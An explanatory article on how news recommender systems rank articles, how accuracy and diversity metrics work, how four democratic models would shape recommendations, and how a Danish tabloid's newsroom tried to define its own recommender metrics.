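# Encoding Editorial and Democratic Values in News Recommender Systems

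## News recommenders and the values editors want from them

A news recommender is software that selects and orders news articles, often differently for each reader. It may suggest stories below an article, order the stories in an app, or assemble part of a front page or daily email. Editors once made all these selections by hand and still make many of them, but there is a lot to choose from. The BBC publishes about 200 items a day, according to Vrijenhoek's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*. Reading them all at one minute each would take more than three hours.

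Most news recommenders rank articles by how likely the reader is to click on them. Editors, public broadcasters and researchers have objected that news serves purposes other than holding attention, and they have tried to build editorial values into the ranking. These are qualities that a news organisation wants its selection of articles to have, such as helping readers encounter opposing views or learn about matters that concern them as citizens. People often agree on the names of these values but disagree about what they mean, which makes the values hard to put into software.

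### From candidate pool to click

*Personalized News Recommendation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual sequence. When a reader opens the site, the system selects a pool of candidate articles from everything available. It scores each candidate for predicted interest and displays the few with the highest scores. It then records what the reader clicks and updates the reader's profile, which affects the scores at the next visit. Developers also train and test new models on these records, which depend on what the previous model displayed.

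The scoring can be quite simple. Higley, Burke and colleagues built POPROX, a research platform that emails subscribers a personalised selection of Associated Press stories, and describe it in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025). Their default model, NRMS, converts the words of each headline into a list of numbers and condenses the headlines a reader has clicked into another such list. It then multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to get the score. If a reader has clicked on tennis headlines, similar headlines get high scores. The calculation does not include any measure of a story's importance or fairness.

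Other designs rank by overall popularity, suggest what readers with similar habits have read, or combine several signals. All of them have to rank articles before many people have had a chance to click, because a news article may be stale within a day or two. Film services and shops mostly don't have this problem, since a film, for example, can find viewers years after its release. *Is This News Still Interesting to You?* (2025) found that article lifetimes vary by topic and by group of readers.

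The system also has little information about its readers. Most visitors to a news site do not log in; they arrive from a search engine or social media and leave soon after. In *Do you MIND?*, Vrijenhoek (2023) examined one day of MSN News records from MIND, a public dataset that Microsoft released for research. Nearly half of the 376,471 recorded interactions came from user codes that appeared only once.

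A news organisation does control its supply of articles. It commissions and edits them, can label them as it likes, and is answerable for its selection in a way that a shop is not for its catalogue. Variety also has a different purpose in news. Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020), in a manifesto from a workshop of computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers, point out that a film service varies its suggestions largely to hedge against wrong guesses about taste. In news, variety is supposed to help people form opinions and live with those who hold different ones.

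### What accuracy measures, and what it misses

In this field, accuracy means how well a ranking agrees with readers' clicks. One common measure, AUC, is the share of all pairs of one clicked and one unclicked article in which the clicked article has the higher score. A random ranking gets about 50% and a perfect ranking gets 100%.

Another measure is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a score for placing clicked items high. Each clicked article contributes an amount that shrinks with its position in the list:

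DCG = sum over clicked articles of 1 / log₂(1 + position)

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

If the reader clicked only one article, NDCG is 1 if the system ranked it first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third and about 0.29 if tenth.

Researchers can compute both measures from old records, but they need live readers to measure click-through rate. This is the share of displayed recommendations, or of displayed lists, that readers click, and the two versions give very different numbers. For example, if a site displays 1,000 lists of five articles and 100 of the lists get one click each, the rate is 2% per recommendation and 10% per list.

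All these are metrics, numbers used to judge recommendations. A click prediction is usually also the objective, the quantity the system is built to maximise or minimise. Systems with similar accuracy can still show readers very different articles. In 2024 the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet supplied the data for a contest in which 145 teams predicted its readers' clicks. Kruse, Polignano and colleagues (2024), in *RecSys Challenge 2024*, report that the winner reached an AUC of 89.2% and the runner-up 88.2%. The organisers then had the systems pick top-five lists from a common pool of 250 new articles. The winner's picks were 42% news and 5% entertainment, while the runner-up's were 4% news and 36% entertainment.

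The leading entries, however, used information that a live system would not have, such as how popular an article later became. When the teams tested their systems without it, the winner's AUC fell to 77.0% and the runner-up's to 82.2%, so it is uncertain how close the two would be in real use. Still, no one could have told from the contest score that one system was delivering mostly hard news, crime and personal finance and the other mostly celebrities and music.

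Vrijenhoek found a milder version of the same thing in the MIND data. Two models, trained on the same records to predict the same clicks, filled the first position differently. LSTUR most often put sport there (24% of lists), while NRMS most often put news there (28%) and put sport there nearly as often as LSTUR did (22%). NRMS put food and drink first in 15% of lists, against 10% for LSTUR, although food made up only 7% of the candidates. The thesis later described one model as prioritising sport and another as nearly always placing food or recipes in the top three, but the published shares show a smaller difference. That difference came from how engineers had designed the models, not from an editor's decision to show readers more recipes.

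Somebody has to choose between systems on grounds other than accuracy. Deciding to predict clicks was already a choice, although it may not look like one. Clicks are a proxy for the reader's interest, which can't be measured directly. A click counts the same whether the reader spends ten minutes on the article or leaves at once, annoyed by the headline, and an article that is never shown can't get any clicks. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, also question the assumption, built into popularity rankings, that the most popular stories matter most to society.

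There is still a reasonable case for using clicks. An important article can only inform people who open it. Readers complain of being overwhelmed by news, and a system that finds what interests them may keep some of them reading. According to Vrijenhoek's thesis, clicks at Ekstra Bladet rose substantially after the newspaper introduced recommenders, and readers went on to further articles instead of leaving after one. Clicks are also easy to collect and available the same day. In *Balancing Needs and Values*, van Es and Nguyen (2026) found that Dutch newsrooms tended to prioritize technical goals that suited immediate business needs, for practical reasons and not out of hostility to other values.

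### Diversity as distance

The value that researchers have worked on most is diversity, and the standard way to measure it in a recommended list is intra-list distance, the average dissimilarity between pairs of articles. For a list R of n articles, with d(i, j) the distance between articles i and j:

ILD(R) = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × sum of d(i, j) over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

With three articles, the score is the mean of three distances. A list might contain (A) a minister defending an asylum bill, (B) an opposition leader attacking the same bill and (C) a recipe for pumpkin soup. Developers usually compute distance from the words of the articles. A and B share most of their vocabulary, so the distance between them might be 0.2, while each might be 0.9 from C. The score is then (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.67. If B is replaced with a football report at distance 0.8 from A and 0.7 from C, the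 score rises to (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.80. The new list counts as more diverse even though it no longer includes the only opposing view of the bill.

Suppose instead that d is 1 when two articles take opposite sides on the bill and 0 otherwise. The first list then scores 0.33 and the second 0, which reverses the order. Everything an editor would care about depends on how d is defined, and the formula doesn't define it. As Vrijenhoek observes, the formula also doesn't specify how much difference is right, and it ignores what else happened that day and what the reader saw the day before.

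The organisers of the Danish contest included a baseline that gave every reader the same five most-clicked articles. It had the highest intra-list diversity of any system in the comparison, 0.84, against 0.77 for the winner and 0.75 for a random selection. The list was varied, but the baseline recommended only five of the 250 articles across the whole readership.

### Published, shown and read

That result depends on where one looks for variety. Diversity of supply concerns what news organisations publish, exposure diversity concerns what readers are shown, and diversity of consumption concerns what they read. These terms are not always used the same way. *Platforms and Exposure Diversity*, an article on media policy, counts discovering and engaging with content as part of exposure. Separating exposure from consumption is useful for recommenders because software controls what appears on a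 screen but has much less control over what people do with it.

The MIND records show how far the three can diverge. These are the shares of five categories, in per cent, that Vrijenhoek found among all articles, among those shown to readers and among those they clicked:

| Category | All articles | Shown | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 30.5 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| Sport | 31.4 | 16.3 | 24.5 |
| Lifestyle | 4.4 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
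| Food and drink | 4.3 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Finance | 5.8 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Sport's share of the articles MSN News showed readers was half its share of the articles published, but it regained much of that loss among the articles readers clicked. Lifestyle's share nearly quadrupled between publication and display. Choosing which articles to show changed the mix most, and it is also the step outsiders know least about, because Microsoft has not explained how MSN News made the selection.

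The best-known worry about exposure is the "filter bubble", in which readers get more and more of what they already like or believe. Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Where are the Values?* that the evidence for it is limited. It also lacks an exact definition, which makes it hard to test. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) found in a live experiment at an established news organisation that personalisation made both exposure and reading more varied.

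### Values that people dispute

*Where are the Values?* is also the broadest survey of the values researchers have tried to add to accuracy. In April 2022, Bauer and colleagues found 609 papers on news recommendation and kept the 183 that dealt with some value beyond accuracy. They counted 40 values. Diversity was the most common, appearing in 62 papers, about a third of the 183 and a far smaller share of the field. Of those 62, 34 dealt with variety of topics and 19 with variety of viewpoints. Serendipity appeared in 20 papers and democracy in 10. Many researchers proposed a recommender for some value but then reported how well it predicted clicks. Accuracy measures such as precision and recall appeared 115 times, while only 11 papers used intra-list similarity, the opposite of intra-list distance.

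Part of the reason is that reasonable people disagree about what these values mean, so defining one means taking a side. Vrijenhoek suggests that diversity may be what philosophers call an essentially contested concept, one that people are unlikely to agree on however long they discuss it. Scholars often avoid the problem by not defining the word. Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues (2020), in *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity*, reviewed two decades of articles on the subject and found a definition in only 54% of the empirical studies that used the term or its near-synonym, pluralism.

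Authors disagree about what viewpoint diversity, meaning variety in the perspectives on an issue, requires. van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025), in *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems*, find that some authors want views from across the political spectrum, while others want those of ethnic, linguistic or marginalised groups. A list of recommendations can be diverse in one sense but not the other. Authors also differ on tone, with some wanting calm and impartial argument and others wanting open conflict between opponents who do not regard each other as enemies. Bernstein and colleagues warn that maximising an arbitrary measure of diversity can leave the news supply fragmented and polarised.

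A serendipitous article is one that the reader did not expect but is glad to have found. Unexpectedness is easy to compute. The Danish contest measured serendipity as the average distance between the recommended articles and those the reader had clicked before, and random selection scored highest. Random articles are unexpected, but whether readers are glad to find them depends on the readers' experience, so Bauer and colleagues class serendipity as a value of user experience. Editors and developers still have to decide how far serendipitous articles should depart from a reader's habits, and whether they are meant to please readers or broaden their knowledge.

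Civic relevance, the importance of an article to people as citizens, is probably the hardest of the three. A common shortcut is to count "hard" news, such as politics and the economy, and to treat sport, crime and celebrities as "soft". By that count, hard news made up 36% of the articles in MIND and 27% of the clicks. But Vrijenhoek cites research suggesting that soft news can be a stepping stone to political participation for people who would otherwise follow no news at all. If so, a recommender that showed less of it might lose the readers it was meant to inform. Relevance may also differ between readers, since a story about hospital waiting lists may matter more than a cabinet reshuffle to some but not to others.

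A further objection is to steering readers at all. Bauer and colleagues quote Natali Helberger, a scholar of information law, and her colleagues, who argue that influencing people's choices, even for good reasons, can conflict with their autonomy and privacy, especially when the aim is to serve society instead of the individual reader. This objection will matter more to people who think citizens should mainly be free to follow their own interests than to people who think democracy needs citizens to hear each other out, and the two groups will want different recommenders.

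## Four democratic models and the recommender each calls for

People who disagree about what diversity in the news means often disagree about what democracy requires. Citizens who only have to choose a government every few years need much less from the news than citizens who are supposed to take part in politics all year round. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek doubt that there is one right kind of diversity, because the right kind depends on the kind of democracy a recommender should support.

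Political theorists compared these ideas long before anyone applied them to software. *Four models of the public sphere in modern democracies* (Ferree, Gamson and colleagues, 2002) compares theories on who should take part in public discussion, when, in what form and for what purpose. *In Search of a Standard* (Strömbäck, 2005) applies similar questions to journalism and concludes that nobody can validly say that the media help or harm democracy without specifying the kind of democracy.

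Helberger (2019) extended this approach to recommenders in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*. She described the liberal, participatory and deliberative models in detail because media researchers use them most, and mentioned a critical model only briefly. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), including Helberger, described the critical model in full in *Recommenders with a mission* and drew up a short list of principles for each of the four models. The models are ideal types, deliberately pure versions of views that people usually mix.

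### The liberal model and the burglar alarm

Under the liberal model, people may live as they like and ignore politics most of the time. They have to respect other people's rights and the rules of democracy, and they should know enough at election time to vote for whoever represents them best. Helberger's version draws on two models that Strömbäck treats separately. In procedural democracy, citizens have no duty to vote, as long as they could if they became dissatisfied enough. In competitive democracy, politicians compete for votes much as firms do for customers, so voters need to know what the government has done and what each party promises.

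In the liberal model, the media should stay independent, watch those in power, warn of crises and report on the parties' plans before an election. Beyond that, readers decide what to read. A liberal recommender therefore follows each reader's interests in topic, style and difficulty, even if they freely choose cat videos and celebrity news. It should not deliberately exclude any opinion, but it may rank popular ones higher because no opinion has a right to an audience. Liberal theory also relies heavily on experts to define issues before politicians decide them, and Helberger suggests that a filter bubble could become an "expertise bubble" that helps these experts learn more about their subject.

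Helberger thinks the first wave of recommenders fitted the liberal model, but she attaches conditions to it. Readers should be able to change the settings, choose between ways of ranking and perhaps read anonymously. The publisher should not nudge readers, or steer their choices through how it presents articles, and should not let advertisers or political parties influence the ranking. A system that guesses readers' interests from their clicks and gives them no control over the result does not meet these conditions, even if its guesses are accurate.

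In *A New Standard of News Quality* (2003), the political scientist John Zaller contrasts two standards for how much political news voters need. Under the "Full News" standard, which he traces to American reformers of about a century ago, the news should give citizens the basic information they need to form and update opinions on all the major issues. Zaller thinks this demands too much of most people. Under his own "burglar alarm" standard, journalists should draw loud attention to acute problems and otherwise leave people alone. This standard is meant for what the historian Michael Schudson called the "monitorial citizen", who keeps an eye on public life the way parents watch their children at a swimming pool. Zaller took the alarm idea from research on the US Congress, which supervises government agencies less by patrolling them than by waiting for people with grievances to complain.

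A story that meets the Burglar Alarm standard is focused, dramatic and entertaining, lets rival parties and interest groups state their views, and appears in so many places that few people could miss it. Such stories should not run too often. Zaller's main test case is Douglas Arnold's study of how local newspapers covered 25 members of Congress, 22 of whom ran for re-election. The five in close races got an average of 81 articles on the general election, and the other 17 got about 18. Under the Full News standard, the newspapers failed voters in the safe seats. Zaller thinks they mostly did their job, because politicians who know that a strong challenger would expose their record have a reason to behave well. He concedes that the Burglar Alarm standard has a drawback, and compares people who rely on it to people who leave their windows open at night.

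Bennett (2003), in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*, replied that American news already sounded alarms constantly, many of them false. In the early 1990s the media reported more and more violent crime while the murder rate was falling. Politicians took up the issue, and harsh sentencing laws followed. Other alarms never go off. If most sitting politicians and many interest groups benefit from safe seats, hardly anyone with influence will complain about the lack of competition. Zaller's standard provides no way to correct either kind of error.

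When developers set up a recommender, somebody has to decide how serious a story must be before every reader gets it, whatever their interests. If the threshold is too low, readers get false alarms and may stop paying attention, and if it is too high, they miss things that matter. Developers can't use clicks to set the threshold, because clicks don't measure importance.

A liberal recommender, or the site around it, should at least provide the burglar alarm. Helberger points out that the common part of a website can carry the essential news, which leaves the recommender free to follow people's tastes. But even people who expect little of citizens disagree about this minimum. Strömbäck argues that the alarm suits procedural democracy better than competitive democracy, since voters who have to judge a government's record need fuller and more reliable information than it gives them.

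### The participatory model

In a participatory democracy, citizens must take an interest in politics. They join associations, try to influence decisions between elections and put the common good ahead of their own preferences. They therefore need to know how decisions are made, who shares their concerns and how to get involved.

The media have to do more than inform citizens. Strömbäck says journalists should let ordinary people set the agenda, report on problems that people have solved as well as those they haven't, and present politics as something readers can join instead of a game between professionals. Helberger describes the media's role as educating and coaching.

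As Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe it, a participatory recommender may give people different articles, but it should give everyone the same topics and match each article's difficulty to its reader. The selection reflects the main viewpoints in society roughly in proportion to their support. Articles can be warm, stirring or emotional, because the aim is to get people to act. The emphasis is on politics, but Helberger would also include other articles for a broad public, so that people can think about the problems of everyday life.

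She would also allow nudging. If someone spends most of their time on sport, the system could suggest some political news, and if they read only one side, it could suggest the other. She acknowledges that the line between educating people and manipulating them is hard to draw. Since editors now decide what citizens ought to know, she thinks they should explain how they select articles, so that the community can judge whether they are choosing well.

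### The deliberative model

Supporters of deliberative democracy also want active citizens, but they don't assume that people already know what they want. They think people should form their opinions through discussion, in which citizens listen, give reasons, get their facts right and are willing to change their minds. Citizens try to reach a decision everyone can accept, or at least to understand why they disagree.

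The media's main job is to provide a forum for this. Strömbäck wants journalists to give space to whoever has a strong argument, not just to those with the most resources or the harshest criticism. If a politician changes position because someone else made a better case, reporters should treat the change as a strength instead of accusing the politician of pandering.

A deliberative recommender focuses on the central topics of public debate and gives equal prominence to several positions on each. It favours impartial, reasoned articles, including background pieces and balanced commentary, and might let readers comment and debate. Helberger suggests it could also give some prominence to public service media where these have the task of supporting public discussion.

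Helberger argues that personalisation does have a place in such a system. With data on a reader's beliefs, the system can find arguments that are new to that reader. It could even show readers where they stand on the political spectrum. The same data would also let it shield them from every challenge to their views, so she sees both the greatest opportunities and the greatest threats under this model. This kind of personalisation also requires the publisher to infer and store people's political opinions, which will bother anyone who cares about privacy as much as liberals do.

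### The critical model and agonism

The philosopher Iris Marion Young objected that the deliberative ideal of calm reason is not neutral. Dispassionate argument is a style of speech that some people have learned and others haven't, and in practice it favours educated white men. If only this style counts as reasonable, listeners won't take people seriously when they speak with anger or through stories about their own lives. Giving everyone an equal chance to speak doesn't solve this problem. Young wanted greeting, storytelling and rhetoric to count as proper forms of political communication.

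In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young also challenged the idea that citizens must put aside their local loyalties and particular affiliations to deliberate. On that view, a migrant worker should not speak as a migrant worker. Defenders of deliberation reply that Young misreads their theory. They accept that stories and rhetoric play a part in politics, but disagree with her about what that part is.

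The critical model starts from objections like these. It holds that citizens should seek out people at the margins of society and question whether those in power give these people their rightful place. The media should give a platform to people who would otherwise go unheard. Vrijenhoek and colleagues reduce the critical recommender to two principles, an emphasis on voices from marginalised groups and an emotional writing style. Such a recommender would nudge readers towards unfamiliar experiences and make room for provocative and even shrill articles. Helberger doubts that anyone would build one under normal market conditions, but thinks it could suit campaigning organisations or public broadcasters.

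Sax (2022), in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, argues that researchers on recommenders have neglected a related theory called agonism, which treats lasting conflict as a legitimate part of democracy. Its best-known advocate is the political theorist Chantal Mouffe. Modern democracies are committed to both liberty and equality, but more of one often means less of the other. Mouffe believes that reasoning cannot show where the balance should be, so every settlement is a political choice that excludes others. If people come to see a settlement as a rational consensus, its opponents will look unreasonable and it becomes hard to challenge. She concludes that democracy needs permanent room for people to reopen such questions.

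Mouffe distinguishes enemies, who try to exclude or destroy each other, from adversaries, who may fight hard over ideas but accept each other's right to take part. She sees the task of politics as turning conflict between enemies into conflict between adversaries, rather than creating as much conflict as possible.

This gives Sax a reason to limit what a critical recommender does. If it showed as much provocative content as possible about, say, vaccines or immigration, readers might come to see their opponents as enemies. In the arguments over Covid, for example, Sax thinks passionate attacks on official policy belong in the news, but an article that portrays people in power as criminals who want to harm the population does not. Sax admits that whoever draws that line gains the kind of power that agonists want to keep open to challenge. One suggestion is to estimate how much provocation each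 reader can tolerate, although Sax thought in 2022 that this could not yet be done reliably. Sax also wants people to be able to see how the recommender works and contest it.

Some critics say Mouffe attacks a caricature of deliberative democracy. The media theorist Lincoln Dahlberg argues that the work of Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher most closely associated with the model, leaves plenty of room for conflict and for speech that isn't coolly rational. If Dahlberg is right, a deliberative recommender could include some of the angry articles that summaries of the model rule out, and the remaining disagreement with Mouffe would mostly be about whether discussion should aim at agreement.

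### Ten articles on a farm-emissions law

Suppose a parliament is about to vote on a law that would make livestock farms pay for their emissions. Parties with 55% of the seats support it, parties with 35% oppose it, and a party with 10% considers it too weak. A newspaper has ten articles on the subject and can recommend three to a reader who owns a restaurant and mostly reads about food and business. The few political articles she has opened favoured stricter environmental rules.

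The numbers in the last four columns show which three articles each recommender would put first, and in what order.

| Article | Position | Tone | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Parliament votes on Thursday | None | Neutral | 3 | | | |
| B. What farms, dairies and restaurants would pay | None | Neutral | 2 | | | |
| C. What the law would do to the price of cheese | None | Light | 1 | | | |
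| D. The environment minister defends the law | For | Calm | | 3 | 3 | |
| E. Villagers who cleaned up their river explain how to speak at the public hearing | For | Rousing | | 1 | | |
| F. An economist argues that production will move abroad | Against | Calm | | | 1 | |
| G. A dairy farmer calls on others to fight the law | Against | Angry | | 2 | | 3 |
| H. An ecologist argues that the limits are too lax | Too weak | Calm | | | 2 | |
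| I. Tenants beside a pig farm call the law a gift to landowners | Too weak | Angry | | | | 2 |
| J. A migrant who milks cows asks why nobody consulted the workers | None of these | Personal, angry | | | | 1 |

The liberal recommender leads with the stories on cheese prices and on the cost to restaurants because they match what the reader usually chooses. It adds the report on Thursday's vote as a "burglar alarm", a story everyone should get. If the front page already carries that report, the recommender could use the third place for something else she likes.

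The participatory recommender gives each view a share of the places based on its support in parliament. With three places, 55%, 35% and 10% come to 1.65, 1.05 and 0.3, which round to two articles for the law, one against and none calling it too weak. The villagers come first because they show that ordinary people can achieve something and tell readers how to take part. The farmer also urges people to act, and the minister sets out the majority's case. Other readers might get different articles, but all would get something about the law. Over many lists, the smallest party's view could still get about a tenth of the places. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say the balance need only hold across all recommendations, not within each list.

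The deliberative recommender gives each of the three positions one place and picks the calmest article for each. The economist comes first because the reader has probably seen few arguments against environmental rules. The result also illustrates Young's worry, since the three speakers are a minister, an economist and an ecologist, and none of them works on a dairy farm or lives next to a pig farm.

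The critical recommender starts with the migrant worker and the tenants. The farmer is harder to place. Farmers are a small group and this one is angry, but they may also have a powerful lobby, and the model doesn't specify who counts as marginalised. An agonist could still include the farmer's column because it lets a committed opponent of the law speak as an adversary. Sax's limit would rule the column out if the farmer called ministers criminals who were plotting to destroy the countryside.

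The liberal list shares no articles with the other three. Someone who read only that list would know when the vote was and what the law might cost her, but would not have read an argument about whether the law was right. Someone who read only the critical list would have heard from people the law affects, but might not know that the vote was on Thursday.

### Where the models conflict

A merit under one of these models can be a fault under another. A liberal recommender can show the restaurant owner stories about cheese prices and her neighbour stories about football, and it doesn't matter if they have none in common. Supporters of the participatory and deliberative models want people to know about the same issues, so that they can act on them or discuss them together. In a list of only three stories, each story about a shared issue leaves one fewer place for the reader's own interests.

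Tone causes a similar problem, because the farmer's anger helps put the column on the participatory and critical lists but keeps it off the deliberative one. Helberger notes that a participatory recommender that succeeded in rousing its readers could still worry someone who wanted a more balanced and conciliatory tone.

The models also differ on how much space each view should get. With equal shares, the party with 10% of the seats gets a third of the places, and so does the majority party with 55%. A supporter of proportional shares could say that this misleads readers about how many people hold each view. A deliberative democrat could answer that a view's popularity has nothing to do with how good the arguments for it are. From a critical perspective, the problem with proportional shares is that they give small groups little space and so keep them small.

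Equal shares also depend on how editors count the positions. Suppose they divide the law's opponents into those who reject any charge and those who would accept a lower one. The opponents now hold two of four positions, so their combined share rises from a third to a half, even though nobody has changed their mind. An editor who chooses equality still has to decide which disagreements are big enough to count as separate positions.

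Because of these conflicts, a general claim that a recommender is bad for democracy is hard to assess. Strömbäck gives the example of the heavy news coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern. The coverage failed by deliberative standards because it did little for rational discussion, and by participatory standards because it presumably didn't get people involved in public life. By competitive standards it succeeded because it exposed wrongdoing, which is the press's job under that model. Under the procedural model it was good journalism as long as people kept watching. Judgements of filter bubbles also depend on the model. Filter bubbles are a serious danger to deliberation, but Helberger argues that they can also help marginalised people find each other and gain the confidence to speak in public.

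### Choosing a model, or several

Vrijenhoek and colleagues hold that no model is inherently better than another and that each media company should choose the one that fits its mission. Helberger likewise finds "no gold standard". This position is sensible as long as people disagree about what democracy is for. If one body imposed a single model on every outlet, it would have great power over public debate. When outlets choose differently, readers can get opposing arguments from one and specialist news from another.

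Some choices are unacceptable under every model. All of Strömbäck's models require the media to respect democratic procedures, and even Helberger's liberal model, the most permissive of her four, rules out manipulating people's political choices. For example, a publisher could not justify secretly burying news about one party as a favour to its rival under any of these models.

The models also rest on predictions about people. The burglar alarm works only if it reaches those who usually ignore politics. A deliberative recommender is supposed to make readers more open-minded, and a participatory one is supposed to get them involved. Experiments can test such predictions. If a recommender built on one of these models doesn't have the effect that justified it, even people who share the model's ideals have a reason to choose another.

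Leaving the choice to publishers may not produce much variety either. Helberger thinks that deliberative recommenders are unlikely on social media and at some commercial outlets, and that critical ones are unlikely wherever the choice is left to the market. If most companies choose what is profitable, most readers will get something close to the liberal model, perhaps without its privacy and user controls. Treating all the models as equal could then mostly serve to defend the liberal one.

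An outlet might mix models instead of choosing one. Strömbäck observes that every existing democracy has elements of all four of his models, so mixing them is not inherently contradictory. Helberger describes several ways to combine them. Editors could put a diverse selection on the front page and use the recommender for background reading. They could give political news more weight before elections and follow people's interests the rest of the time. Or they could offer one recommender for general readers and another for experts. Vrijenhoek and colleagues also allow changes within a model. For example, a publisher using the deliberative model might aim for a good balance of background articles and opinion pieces instead of equal space for each view.

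The easiest solution is to separate the sections, so that a newspaper could apply deliberative principles to politics and liberal ones to food and sport. But the restaurant owner may go straight from a search engine to a recipe and never see the politics section. Changing the rules at election time would not help her either if parliament votes on the farm law between elections. The editors could send her an alarm, but they would need a threshold for sending it and would again face Bennett's problem of false and missed alarms. Within a single list of three items, they can't give the three positions both equal and proportional shares.

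Mixing models also makes it easy to justify almost any result afterwards. A publisher could call a list with one dominant view participatory, a dull list deliberative and a list of celebrity stories liberal. To prevent this, the publisher would have to say in advance which model applies to each part of the site and what would count as a failure.

It is uncertain how far ideal types can guide a newsroom. Bennett thinks it is unrealistic to expect journalists to adopt a single standard, since commercial pressure, technology and professional norms all affect what they publish. But he also thinks an ideal can be useful even when nobody fully achieves it. Journalists never deliver the Full News, but the attempt keeps some false alarms out of the paper. Vrijenhoek and colleagues likewise present their work as a starting point for discussion, not a set of requirements. They warn of the "formalism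 trap", the mistake of thinking a formula can capture the full meaning of a disputed social concept.

The models are probably most useful for revealing specific disagreements among people who agree in general terms. Everyone in a newsroom may want balanced coverage of the farm law but disagree about whether a party with a tenth of the seats should get a tenth of the space or a third. People's jobs will affect their answers. Sax cites interviews by the researcher Balázs Bodó with editors, technologists and managers at a dozen European quality news organisations, whose views on how to use recommenders varied with their roles. If journalists stay out of the design, technologists and business managers may gain more say over which kind of diversity readers get, and they may settle on a democratic model without discussing one.

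## Who sets the values, and how newsrooms state them

*Beyond clicks! Value-driven recommendations*, a project of the Dutch publisher DPG Media and two universities, lists political neutrality, factual and understandable news, varied content and a broad audience as values that matter besides clicks. Before engineers can build any of these values into a recommender, they need to know which property of an article counts, how to find it in the data, what to compare it with and how much is enough.

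Suppose a newspaper promises every reader a good mix of subjects. To check this, an engineer could give each article a category and compare each recommended list with everything the newspaper published that day. If 40% of the day's articles were news, 30% sport, 20% entertainment and 10% business, a matching list of ten would have about four news articles, three on sport, two on entertainment and one on business.

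The newspaper could have chosen differently at each step. It could have used the editors' front page as its standard instead of its whole output. It could also have applied the promise to a week of lists instead of to each one, which would let it show a reader only football on Monday and still keep the promise. If the editors ask only for "a good mix", the engineer has to make these choices alone.

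### Rules, and a link that editors rejected

Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC, Der Spiegel and the Los Angeles Times. Almost all of them relied on "business rules", which filter or reorder what the recommender proposes. At one organisation, weather stories have a clear expiry date. At another, a rule removes political titles from lists headed "if you liked", because the organisation doesn't want to promote a political persuasion. The second organisation's teams have written similar rules in different ways, so the same policy may work differently across its products.

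One interviewee described a mistake that no rule had covered. A recommender that matched articles by content linked a story about arson at a New York synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day. Editors told the team that this might be inappropriate. The two articles probably shared many words, so the link was good by the system's measure.

It is hard to write a rule that prevents this. If engineers blocked every link between stories about Jewish people and stories about the Holocaust, they would also block a useful link from the trial of a former camp guard to an article on the camp. The interviewee's organisation often shows recommendations to editors in an internal review, which helps them spot bad pairings. A review can catch mistakes that no rule covers, but only in the lists that editors check.

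### Four workshops at a Danish tabloid

Vrijenhoek's thesis describes an attempt to get the newsroom at Ekstra Bladet to write metrics instead of rules. Ekstra Bladet reaches almost 30% of Danes online each week, but only 36% of people in a 2025 survey said they trusted it, compared with 85% for the public broadcaster's news. Editorial, technical, business and strategy staff met for four two-hour sessions, with seven to ten people at each. The first three sessions were two weeks apart, and the last was a few months later.

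In the first session, participants discussed Ekstra Bladet's mission and how a good or bad recommender could affect it. They described the newspaper as fast, critical and entertaining, and as a voice for ordinary people. They hoped a recommender would show readers articles they had missed, but feared it would feed them soft news until the site no longer felt like Ekstra Bladet. One participant didn't mind bias as long as the newsroom decided its direction.

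In the second session, participants wrote down what each recommender should do, why, where on the site, for whom and when, and then voted on which objectives mattered most. This led them to consider several recommenders instead of one. A block on the front page would offer a good mix of current topics, and another would show infrequent readers the big stories they had missed. The recommender below an article would be designed only to get the next click. Participants also wanted to avoid showing some content to readers it would put off. One example was the "page 9 girl", a photo of a woman in lingerie that has a loyal audience. Only one of the session's seven participants came from the editorial side, and four from the technical team.

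The third session was about metrics. For each one, the participants had to decide what to measure, what to compare it with and what value they wanted to see. They designed four, and the researchers added three more from the discussion. The researchers then programmed all seven, using a public dataset of Ekstra Bladet's articles and clicks. The data often didn't contain what the participants had in mind, so the researchers used proxies:

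| Metric | What participants wanted | What the prototype measured |
|---|---|---|
| Topic distribution | A mix typical of Ekstra Bladet in every block | How far the categories in a list differ from those of all published articles |
| Surprise | Unfamiliar topics the reader might still like | How far the topics differ from those the reader has read about |
| Niche interests | Specialist stories that reach the few who want them | Share of articles in the bottom quarter for page views |
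| Newsworthiness | Serious news at the top of the page | Share of hard news, with more weight for higher positions |
| Valuable content | Articles that earn money, and the newspaper's own work before agency copy | Share of articles behind the paywall |
| Active and expired stories | No articles that later events have overtaken | Days since publication |
| Page 9 | Only for readers who want it | Whether those who get it have opened it before |

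Some of these proxies left out an important part of the idea they stood for. One participant had said that a surprising article should also come with some sign that the reader would be interested. The prototype measured only unfamiliarity, so even random articles could score well. The paywall label was an equally rough proxy for the newspaper's own journalism, because it would miss a free article by one of the newspaper's reporters.

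In the fourth session, the participants used the metrics to compare four algorithms, one of which picked articles at random. Both journalists and technical staff mostly read the graphs correctly but didn't trust themselves to do so. The participants had defined newsworthiness as the share of hard news, but now they thought an article was newsworthy if its topic mattered at that moment. Drones had long been a niche topic, for example, but after people spotted Russian drones over Copenhagen, any news about drones was breaking news.

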